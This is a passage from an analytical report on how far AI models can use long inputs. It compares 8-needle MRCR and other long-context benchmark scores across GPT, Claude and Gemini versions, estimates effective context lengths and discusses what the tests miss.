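| 512K–1M | – | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Nearly all the progress is in the bottom three rows. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but on the longest inputs it doubled the score of GPT-5.4, which had come out seven weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol then gained ten points on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and none on longer ones. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score in both ranges.

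The first two columns also show how far off an extrapolation can be. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored within about two points of each other at every length up to 256,000 tokens. A straight line fitted to GPT-5.4's six scores up to that length, using Epoch AI's method, predicts 79% for the next range and 76% for the one after, but the measured scores were 57.5% and 36.6%. *Long Context Benchmarks* pointed out in March 2026 that GPT-5.2's curve had looked close to perfect partly because it stopped at 256,000 tokens. The 877,000-token record of June 2025 relied on the same kind of extrapolation.

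### Where each model falls below 80%

Because of that sharp bend, fitting a single line to all of a model's scores is a poor way to find its 80% length here. It would give 220,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 61,000 for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 did just as well at every length tested on both models. GPT-5.4's estimate would be lower only because OpenAI also tested it on longer inputs.

It is safer to interpolate between the last score above 80% and the first one below. Each score covers a range of lengths, and the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable length to assign it. That midpoint is about 362,000 tokens for the 256,000 to 512,000 range and about 724,000 for the next. GPT-5.5 falls from 81.5% to 74.0% between them, or 7.5 points in one doubling. At that rate, it drops the 1.5 points to 80% in a fifth of a doubling, so its 80% length is 362,000 × 2^0.2, or about 416,000 tokens.

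Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also belongs in the series. Its *System Card* (2026) reports 8-needle scores for inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and for inputs of roughly 524,000 to 1 million. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the model scored 91.9% on the shorter inputs and 78.3% on the longer ones. At maximum effort, it scored 93.0% and 76.0%. The card reports no scores for inputs between 256,000 and roughly 524,000 tokens, so the model's 80% length is less certain.

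| Release | Model | 80% length with eight needles (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,700 to 11,300 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 142,000 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 520,000 to 610,000 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 168,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 416,000 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 568,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | at least 724,000 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry is a range because Epoch AI reported only that the model passed 80% at the 8,000-token setting and not at any longer setting. If that setting covers 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, as OpenAI's does, the model's score drops below 80% somewhere between the middle of that range and the middle of the next.

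The 80% length grew at least 64-fold from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra if it started at 11,300 tokens, and at least 128-fold if it started at 5,700. The two releases are 455 days (1.25 years) apart, so the length grew at least 28-fold a year (64^(1/1.25)) in the first case and at least 49-fold a year (128^(1/1.25)) in the second.

The starting point for that floor could be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Epoch AI's combined measure, but another model of the time may have done better with eight needles. Gemini was also scored before OpenAI corrected the faulty reference answers, and those errors may have lowered its score by a few points. If the best model of June 2025 crossed 80% one range higher, the floor drops to between 16-fold and 28-fold a year. OpenAI's own series avoids both problems, because OpenAI ran every test on the same version. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the 80% length rose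 at least fivefold in about nine months, which is at least ninefold a year.

All of these rates are far above the growth of flagship models' windows, which stayed at about 1 million tokens throughout.

The rise was also much faster at first than the average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached at least 520,000 tokens eight months after the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is growth of roughly 300-fold to 1,100-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold, though on a different test. Over the next seven months, the record rose by a factor of at least 1.2 to 1.4, but these scores don't show how much more it would have risen with longer inputs.

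### The window as a ceiling

Because a model can't use text that it can't accept, ability can grow faster than the window only while it is catching up. Suppose the 80% length is *E* and the window is *W*, and they grow by factors of *g* and *w* a year. The share of the window that the model can use, *E*/*W*, grows by *g*/*w* a year, and it reaches 1 after

ln(*W*/*E*) / ln(*g*/*w*)

years. From then on, the two lengths can only grow together.

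In June 2025, the best model could pass the 8-needle test on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, while the window was 1 million tokens, about 125 times as long. If the window stayed the same size (*w* = 1), ability would have caught up in about seven months at 3,000-fold growth a year, or about eleven months at 200-fold. It took at most fifteen months, because GPT-6 Astra had caught up by September 2026, and another model may have done so earlier without a published score.

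Once a model reaches the ceiling, the measured growth rate starts to fall, even if ability keeps growing. GPT-6 Astra's 64-fold to 128-fold lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro works out to growth of 28-fold to 49-fold a year if the series ends with Astra's release. If no one has published a measurement at longer lengths by 5 December 2026, the same lead works out to only 16-fold to 25-fold a year, because the lead is then spread over a year and a half. Someone who fitted a trend to such data could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

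Developers can sometimes test their models on slightly longer inputs than customers can use. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, and with Anthropic's, some of the conversations in the longest range exceed the 1 million tokens that its public service allows. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on them in an internal setup without that limit. The model's score on only the conversations that fit within the limit was within one percentage point of its score on the full set. Some of the longest conversations may also exceed GPT-6 Astra's public input limit of 922,000 tokens.

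A larger context window would let benchmarks measure more growth, but it wouldn't by itself improve a model's ability to use long inputs. GPT-5.4 accepted about a million tokens but could pass the 8-needle test only on inputs up to about a sixth of that length.

### Results that don't fit a smooth rise

#### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Anthropic's scores jumped and then fell back. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 10.8% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Picking one of the eight matching replies at random would average about 12.5%, even with no partial credit for wrong picks. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the longest inputs, at 18.5%, which greater length can't explain. Less than five months later, Opus 4.6 scored above 90% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and above 75% on the longest inputs.

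Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026 and scored only 59.2% and 32.2%. The first score puts its 80% length below about 180,000 tokens, less than half its predecessor's.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi writes that, as he understands it, Opus 4.6 got its high scores by using a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Opus 4.7 users can no longer set a fixed budget and have to rely on adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason. He also links several of Opus 4.7's other weak results to how adaptive thinking works in that version.

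The loss of the fixed budget can't be the whole reason, because Opus 4.6 did about as well without one as with one, scoring 93.0% and 76.0% with adaptive thinking at maximum effort. For the explanation to hold, Opus 4.7 must also do much less thinking on these questions than Opus 4.6 did. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing how many tokens each model used on them.

In its defence, Anthropic criticises the test, which it has been phasing out. It argues that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that needle retrieval matters less than applied work. It prefers GraphWalks, which asks a model to trace connections through a long list, and on which Opus 4.7 improved. Huang and colleagues provide some support for Anthropic's view, having found almost no relationship between models' rankings on 8-needle MRCR and on code.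 But Anthropic had presented Opus 4.6 as the state of the art on MRCR only ten weeks earlier, which makes the timing of its criticism suspect. The test also measured a real difference between the models, since Opus 4.7 was much less likely than Opus 4.6 to return the right passage from a long conversation containing eight similar ones.

The next version seems to have recovered, at least on shorter inputs. In June 2026, Uzar reported that Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum reasoning effort, ranked second on Context Arena's summary measure for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The result is from Google's version of the 8-needle test, so it can't go in the table above.

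#### Google's models

Google's models improved greatly on medium-length inputs and much less on the longest ones. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists their 8-needle scores:

| Model | Up to 128K | 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 26.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored eight points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in the first column and the same in the second. After correcting for lucky guesses among the eight replies, a score of 26.3% means a model identified the right one only about 16% of the time. In independent tests by Context Arena, which Anthropic cites, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% on the longest inputs, while the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.6%.

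According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, the 2024 *Michelangelo* paper, which introduced MRCR, found that GPT and Claude models did better on short inputs but declined faster, while Gemini models started lower and held up better towards 1 million tokens. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens, but at 1 million Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.8%, two and a half times Gemini's score. Google had been selling million-token windows for about two years by then, so offering a long window early evidently didn't ensure that its models used it well.

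In the spring of 2026, flagship models with windows of the same size scored anywhere from 26% to 78% on the longest inputs, so any growth estimate depends on which models it follows. The record series includes only the best scores. Someone who used a different developer's model, or upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, would have seen a different trend.

### How comparable are the scores?

Developers ran most of these tests on their own models and chose the settings. OpenAI used its "xhigh" reasoning effort for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but reported the highest score at any effort level for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Picking the best of several runs raises a score slightly even if the settings make no difference, because scores vary by chance. OpenAI also ran some tests in a research environment that may give slightly different output from its public products. Anthropic averaged five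 trials for Opus 4.6.

Reported scores for the same model can differ widely. For GPT-5.2 with eight needles at 256,000 tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* found three figures: 77.0% and 70.0%, both attributed to OpenAI, and 63.9% from Context Arena. It suggests that they differ in reasoning effort and in how the scores are combined, with 70.0% as an average over all lengths up to 256,000. But 70.0% can't simply be that average, because GPT-5.2 did better on shorter inputs and the plain average of its six ranges is about 90%. The 13-point gap between the highest and lowest figures is much larger than GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2, which was about two points.

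An error of 13 points would greatly change some rows of the series. For example, GPT-5.4's score falls by nearly 7 points per doubling of input length around 128,000 tokens, so the error would change its 80% length almost fourfold. The error matters less for the overall rise, which is at least 64-fold, and it is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4's 36.6% and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on the longest inputs. OpenAI measured both scores on the same version of the test.

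There is little independent confirmation of the latest scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, Willison wrote that OpenAI might have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs, but he hadn't yet tried the model. OpenAI's table gives no long-context scores for competitors, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No 8-needle scores appear to have been published for the newest flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. One of them may score higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, or considerably lower, just as Opus 4.7 scored considerably lower than Opus 4.6.

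### A test with almost nothing left to measure

The 8-needle test is now close to saturation for the best model, as the needle-in-a-haystack test was by 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and a better model could gain at most 3.7 points on the longest inputs.

The scores near 100% are also useless for estimating how far the ability extends. GPT-6 Astra lost 3.7 points between the two longest ranges. If that loss repeated with every doubling of input length, its score would fall to 80% at about 15 million tokens, some 15 times its window. If it had scored 98% in the last range instead of 96.3%, it would have lost only 2 points, and the same calculation would give about 370 million. A difference of less than two points, which a change of settings can easily produce, would therefore multiply the estimate by 24. A gradual decline also may not stay gradual,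 since GPT-5.4's performance collapsed beyond 256,000 tokens.

A harder version with 16 or 32 needles would separate the leading models again, as the 8-needle version did after the 2-needle one became too easy. It would also shorten the 80% lengths, reopening the gap between ability and the window, so ability could again grow faster than the window. How close models are to using their whole window therefore depends on how hard a task the tester sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% over much of its window with two needles in June 2025, but no model did so with eight needles until eight to fifteen months later.

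## Do harder long-context tests show the same progress?

Harder tests also show models getting better at long inputs, but several show smaller gains than MRCR, and none has enough comparable results to calculate a growth rate. The difference was largest in the spring of 2026. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 13 points on three synthetic tasks with inputs of up to 1 million tokens, but by one point on four more realistic tasks.

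### Matching without shared words

NoLiMa's needles share no key words with the questions. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to connect the museum with Helsinki to recognise the needle.

In early 2025, Modarressi and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it showed how much earlier scores had depended on matching words.

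Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. The objection has some force, but GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on short inputs, so it had the knowledge. On longer inputs, it lost the ability to apply that knowledge to the right sentence.

### What happens when only the length changes

Chroma ran a cleaner version of the experiment in July 2025. It kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text, so a harder question couldn't explain lower scores on longer inputs. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

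Chroma wrote eight needles for each question and measured how close each was in meaning to the question. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, scores fell for all the needles, and fell faster for the less similar ones. Since the models could answer the same questions on short inputs, the extra text must have caused the decline.

Scores fell further when the input also contained distractors, which resemble the needle but don't answer the question. For a needle about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. Four distractors lowered scores more than one did, and the drop grew with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

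Unexpectedly, the position of the needle made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 experiment, where models missed information in the middle. Another surprise was that all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. Chroma doesn't know why, but tests that use jumbled filler may overstate how well models find information in coherent text.

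The company also tried a more realistic task, with 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning raised both scores, but the scores with the full history were still lower.

Chroma sells a database for retrieving text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. It published its code, so others can check the results or repeat the tests on newer models. The report only covers models up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement on 8-needle MRCR, so it can't show whether the decline has shrunk since.

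### Tracing and counting

RULER adds tasks that a model can't complete by finding one passage. Mai and Attia sort its 13 tasks into four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, combining information from the whole input, and answering questions. In a tracing task, the model might read that X1 is 500, X2 equals X1 and X3 equals X2, with thousands of words between the statements, and have to identify which variables equal 500. In a task that requires combining information, it might have to find the most common words in the input.

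By RULER's average score, leading models were already using their whole context windows in 2024, so ability could grow only as fast as the windows did. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 89.1% at its full window of 128,000 tokens, above RULER's cut-off of 85.6%. Subquadratic's SubQ Savant scores 92.6% at its full window of 4 million tokens. Its effective length is at least 31 times GPT-4o's, but its window is also about 31 times as long.

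An average score can hide large differences between tasks. Verma found that Qwen3-8B can reliably retrieve planted strings at a length where it usually fails to follow a chain of references. At that length, someone could rely on the model to look up an invoice number but not to work out which supplier caused a delay.

OOLONG makes counting harder by spreading the relevant facts across the whole input and requiring the model to classify each one before combining them. Skipping part of the input can therefore change the answer. To give an invented example, the model might have to decide whether complaints outnumber compliments in several thousand short, unlabeled messages.

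When the *Oolong* paper came out in November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Six months later, Huang and colleagues used OOLONG's synthetic half in ATLAS, their comparison of 26 models, because leading models had saturated RULER's counting tasks. They don't list GPT-5.2's OOLONG score, but their averages imply it was at least 76% over inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (this reference's calculation). That suggests progress since GPT-5, but how much is unclear because the later figure includes shorter, easier inputs.

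### Following links in a graph

GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between nodes whose names are meaningless strings of characters. In the simpler of its two kinds of question, the model lists a node's parents, meaning all the nodes that link directly to it. In the harder kind, breadth-first search, the model starts from a node and follows links outwards for a given number of steps. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects later steps.

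The score, called F1, penalises both missing and extra nodes. It is twice the number of correct nodes, divided by the number of nodes in the model's list plus the number in the right answer. If the right answer has 10 nodes and the model lists 12, of which 9 are correct, the score is 18/22, or 82%.

On inputs below 128,000 tokens, scores on breadth-first search rose quickly and then levelled off near the top. AI Stats' *Graphwalks Bfs (<128k)*, which collects developers' own figures, lists 77.3% for o3 in April 2025, 78.3% for GPT-5 in August, 94% for GPT-5.2 in December and 93% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Longer inputs leave much more room to improve, as these scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement in April 2026 show:

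| Model | Search, 256K | Search, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 9.4% | 82.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2% | – | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | – | 93.6% | – |

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 in every column, with the largest gains on the longest searches. Its MRCR scores also improved. But which developer is ahead depends on the test. Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on both GraphWalks tasks at 256,000 tokens but trails it by 28 points on 8-needle MRCR at similar lengths.

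Developers also report GraphWalks scores differently, which makes them easy to confuse. R&D World says Anthropic combines the results for 256,000 and 1 million tokens into one search score, while OpenAI lists them separately. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* ranks Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0%, then Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. The GPT-5.5 figure covers only the longest inputs. A plain average of its two scores (this reference's calculation) is 59.6%, which would put it about 2 points behind Opus 4.6 instead of 16.

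A more basic problem is that longer GraphWalks inputs contain larger graphs. Chroma notes that the model then has more to search through, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. GPT-5.4's fall from 62.5% to 9.4% is partly due to the harder puzzle. Comparing two models at the same length avoids this problem, since both search graphs of the same size.

### Reasoning over real documents

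Synthetic tests are easy to lengthen and score, but few people need to trace links between random strings. Four test collections use at least some natural text instead.

LongBench v2, published in 2024, reported that o1-preview answered 57.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for human experts who had 15 minutes per question. In December 2026, Subquadratic reported 68% for SubQ Savant. Random guessing would score 25%, so a rise of ten points in two years is real but modest. Savant is a relatively cheap model, and a flagship model would probably do better.

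AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that each require evidence from several documents, most often company reports. The document sets average about 99,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), human testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, though every question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

The best AA-LCR score in August 2025 was 69.3%, by o3. Kimi K3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The leader's share of wrong answers has therefore dropped from 31% to 11%. Cheaper models have improved too. Subquadratic reports 81.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, well above o3's score.

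Changes in grading may explain a small part of the rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including AA-LCR, and found that more reliable grading raised scores slightly. AA-LCR has 100 questions, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the order of the top three is uncertain. Neither effect is large enough to explain a gain of 19 points.

These documents would have fitted into most flagship models' context windows in 2024, so larger windows did not cause the improvement on AA-LCR. Window sizes also stayed about the same while scores improved.

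*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 1,500 questions in English and Chinese on 25 kinds of task. The questions are divided equally among six input lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some tasks depend on one part of a document, while others, such as finding every contradiction, depend on all of it. Most of the 46 models tested had effective lengths shorter than their advertised windows, and better training on long inputs helped more than increasing model size.

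However, LongBench Pro would be a poor starting point for measuring progress. Five leading models of 2025 drafted the questions, and human reviewers counted a question as challenging if at least one of the five got it wrong. This selects for questions that those particular models get wrong. A later model with different weaknesses could score higher without being better at long inputs in general.

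HELM Long Context was an attempt to compare models under identical conditions. In September 2025, Mai and Attia gave ten models 100 questions from each of five tasks: two from RULER, two based on novels, and MRCR. The tasks based on novels use changed names for the main characters, which makes it harder to answer from memory. Mai and Attia excluded inputs above roughly 128,000 words so that every model could accept every input. The comparison is fair for one date and one range of lengths, but it doesn't include a curve of scores by input length that could be used to estimate a model's effective length.

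### Eight abilities at once

ATLAS, published in May 2026, combines several of these tests. Huang and colleagues ran 26 models on 6,438 questions covering eight abilities. For seven of the abilities, input length doubles in steps from 8,000 tokens (32,000 for code) to 1 million. The last column below shows how closely the models' ranking on each ability matches their ranking on retrieval at up to 128,000 tokens, where 1 means an identical order.

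| Layer | Ability | What the model does | Match with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Retrieval | 8-needle MRCR, with no partial credit | – |
| Foundational | Aggregation | Counts and compares facts (OOLONG) | 0.80 |
| Foundational | Reasoning | Follows links (GraphWalks) | 0.86 |
| Application | Question answering | Finds all the passages relevant to a question | 0.70 |
| Application | Learning from examples | Classifies a new item using labelled ones | 0.80 |
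| Application | Code | Answers questions about software and fixes faults | 0.07 |
| Application | Memory | Recalls details from long conversations | 0.69 |
| Application | Real documents | Answers LongBench v2 and AA-LCR questions | not listed |

The foundational tasks include all the information needed to answer them. The application tasks also require knowledge, instruction-following or conversational skill. Huang and colleagues score real documents separately, at their original lengths.

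#### How the scoring works

For each ability, ATLAS measures the area under the curve of score against input length. This produces an average in which long inputs count most, because the gap between 512,000 and 1 million tokens is much wider than the gap between 8,000 and 16,000. In the average for inputs up to 1 million tokens, the three longest input lengths carry 82% of the weight (this reference's calculation).

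The overall score is the harmonic mean of the foundational average, the application average and the score on real documents. One low score pulls down a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54.

#### Two layers that only partly agree

At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, scores on the two layers share only 61% of their variation between models, so a model's foundational score is a useful but rough guide to its application score. Fifteen of the 26 models rank at least four places higher in one layer than in the other, and one of them differs by 12 places.

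That model is Kimi K2.6, which ranks 18th on foundational tasks and 6th on applications. It scores only 35.6% on retrieval but 95.2% on learning from examples. GPT-5.2 shows the reverse pattern, ranking 3rd on foundational tasks and 12th on applications, with 41.4% on code. Qwen3.6-Plus ranks first on retrieval and 22nd on code. When the average includes inputs of up to 1 million tokens, the layers agree more closely, sharing 73% of their variation.

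#### Ranks that change with length

Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million changes the rank of 20 models, seven of them by two places or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 77.8 to 77.1 over the shorter range, but Opus 4.6 leads by 70.6 to 68.5 over the longer one. This change of leader is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first gap is well within the margin of error and the second is about as large as the margin.

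GPT-5.2's fall from 4th to 8th is clearer, but much of it may come from the size of its window. When an input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues removed the middle and tested the model on what remained. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so at 1 million tokens it received less than half of the text. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, and its score dropped by 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000. Text that a model can't accept is as useless to users as text it can't understand, but a score that mixes the two problems makes it harder to compare the model's ability with the size of its window.

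Longer inputs also hurt some abilities more than others in models whose windows are large enough, so one number can't describe how much of their windows these models use. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts about 1 million tokens. When the range of input lengths extends to 1 million tokens instead of 128,000, its average retrieval score drops from 85.0% to 49.7%, but it still scores 98.3% on learning from examples. Across the 26 models, scores fall most on retrieval and question answering and least on code.

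#### Did all the abilities improve together?

Differences between models at one date don't show how fast each ability is growing. Every ability could improve tenfold while the models' rankings still differed as much from one ability to another. Models could also rank in the same order on two abilities that are improving at very different speeds.

ATLAS has some evidence on this because it tested successive versions of three developers' models. The table shows how many points each newer version gained, calculated for this report from the published averages. "Applications" leaves out real documents, which have their own column.

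| Older and newer model | Foundational, up to 128K | Foundational, up to 1M | Applications, up to 128K | Applications, up to 1M | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | +19.8 | +30.8 | +3.3 | +19.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +6.0 | +7.8 | +6.2 | +6.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | +3.4 | +13.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +1.5 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved much more on the foundational tasks than on the applications, while Google's model improved about equally on both. Over the shorter range, where Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could both read almost everything, Opus 4.6's gain on applications was a sixth of its gain on foundational tasks. Opus 4.6 looks like an exception over the longer range, but its window was five times as large as Opus 4.5's, so it could read text that Opus 4.5 never received.

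None of the gains on real documents is larger than the margin of error. GPT-5.5 barely improved on GPT-5.4 on the application tasks, even though scores there are far from saturated. It averages only 56% on inputs of up to 1 million tokens.

This comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the models in each pair are only months apart. Opus 4.6 also ran at a higher effort setting than Opus 4.5. But the same team ran the same questions on all six models, which makes these scores more comparable than scores collected from different announcements.

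### What this means for a growth rate built on two tests

Epoch AI's estimate is based on 2-needle MRCR and Fiction.liveBench. ATLAS classifies MRCR as one of three foundational tasks. It doesn't include Fiction.liveBench, which is closer to an application because it requires a model to understand a story. Neither test covers code, counting or comparing several real documents.

The figure of 3,000-fold a year is therefore best read as the rate of improvement at finding passages and following stories. MRCR scores probably predict performance on other synthetic tasks fairly well, because MRCR's rankings closely match those for GraphWalks and OOLONG, but they predict performance on code much less well. When developers improve retrieval faster than other abilities, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.5, a rate based partly on MRCR will overstate progress on long-context work in general.

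The bias may not always be in that direction, since Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 on MRCR but better on GraphWalks. An average over more tests would have varied less in both cases.

### Could any of these tests give a growth rate?

None of the tests described here can measure how fast effective length is growing. A test would need scores at several lengths for leading models released over a year or more, and those scores would have to cross the cut-off within the tested range.

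AA-LCR has the best record of results over time, and it shows that the leading model's accuracy at roughly 100,000 tokens passed 80% sometime after August 2025. But nearly all its inputs are about that length, so it can't show how much longer the documents could get before accuracy fell back below 80%. LongBench v2 covers a wide range of lengths, but its short and long documents come with different mixes of questions, so a curve of accuracy against length would also reflect differences in subject matter.

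Context Rot, LongBench Pro and ATLAS do vary the length, but each is a single round of tests on models from a limited period. RULER has been in use since 2024, but leading models pass its usual cut-off even at their maximum input length, so it measures growth in window size rather than in the ability to use long inputs.

GraphWalks comes closest to showing the same progress. On its parents task, GPT-5.4's score falls from 82.8% at 256,000 tokens to 44.4% at 1 million. If scores drop by the same number of points each time the input doubles, GPT-5.4 falls to 80% at about 283,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 at about 399,000. The length at which the models score 80% therefore rose 1.4-fold in seven weeks, compared with 2.5-fold on 8-needle MRCR (again this reference's own calculations). Both models have windows of about 1 million tokens, so on this test, too, ability grew while the window stayed about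 the same size.

Seven weeks is far too short a period to calculate an annual rate from, and the series has a gap after that because OpenAI's long-context table for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, contains only MRCR scores. The model came close to a perfect score on MRCR, but it might have improved by a similar amount on GraphWalks or by much less.

The tests with scores from different dates nevertheless all show improvement. Leading models have improved on GraphWalks, AA-LCR and, more slowly, LongBench v2, while flagship context windows hardly grew. Only MRCR and Fiction.liveBench provide evidence of growth by factors of tens or thousands a year. Finding out whether other abilities are growing anywhere near that fast would require running the same ATLAS questions on models from late 2026 and publishing the scores at each length.

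## Which real long-context tasks do the benchmarks miss?

Epoch AI qualified its estimate by saying that many long-context tasks are probably harder than MRCR and Fiction.liveBench, and that some useful material doesn't fit in even the longest context windows. Later tests support the first caveat. Models did much worse at working through a long session or learning unfamiliar rules from a document than at finding a passage, sometimes on inputs of only a few thousand tokens.

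### How large are real collections of documents?

Epoch AI estimates sizes with rules of thumb: 10 tokens per line of code, 4/3 tokens per word, and 250 to 500 words per page. The table shows this reference's own calculations, which apply these rules to three invented but plausible collections.

| Collection | Assumed size | Tokens | Million-token windows filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebase | 2 million lines | 20 million | 20 |
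| Legal case file | 20,000 pages | 6.7 to 13.3 million | 7 to 13 |
| One person's work email for a year | 12,500 messages of 100 words | 1.7 million | 1.7 |

A flagship model with a million-token window can take in about 100,000 lines of code, or 1,500 to 3,000 pages. The codebase would not fit even in the record 10-million-token window. The email would fit in that window, though attachments and quoted replies could make it several times larger.

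Exceeding the context window matters most when an answer depends on many parts of the collection at once and nobody knows in advance which parts, because a search may miss some.

### Changing a large codebase consistently

If a developer changes a function to return times in UTC instead of local time, every piece of code that uses the result has to change too, including code that stores it under another name. One missed place can put a wrong time on an invoice. A question-and-answer test doesn't measure whether a model finds every place that needs changing, because it grades one answer, usually drawn from a few places in the text.

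LongCodeEdit, a test from the blogger nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, covers part of the work. The blogger took Python functions from an existing set of coding problems and made two subtle changes to one, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The model receives this function among many intact ones, followed by the test cases for all of them, and has to find the faulty function and repair it on the first attempt.

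GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed accurate up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast did so only up to somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000, although it accepts 2 million. These lengths are rough because nrehiew used 20 problems per length, which gives a score of 90% a standard error of nearly 7 points. The models also date from 2025.

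A harder version replaces the test cases with more functions, so the model must judge each function by its written description alone. Scores at 8,000 tokens were 60% to 70%, compared with about 90% for the best models on the easier version. Models did about as badly when they only had to name the faulty function, so most failures came from not finding the fault.

The functions in LongCodeEdit don't depend on each other, so a repair to one never requires a change to another. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find a fault in a lot of code, but not whether it can keep a large change consistent.

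SlopCodeBench, from the data company Snorkel AI, tests consistency differently, by measuring how the quality of a codebase degrades as AI agents work on it. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting passed 69% of checkpoints by the loosest of three standards and 16% by the strictest. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 74% and 14%. Current flagship models can therefore get the core of most steps right and still fail the full set of requirements. The scores don't separate the effect of a growing codebase from the difficulty of the steps, so we can't derive an effective context length from them.

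### Acting over a long session

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, builds much of its own input as it works. It decides which emails to open and which tables to query, and the results stay in its context with its earlier mistakes. It can fail because it never looked in the right place. This can't happen in a question-and-answer test, because the tester supplies all the text.

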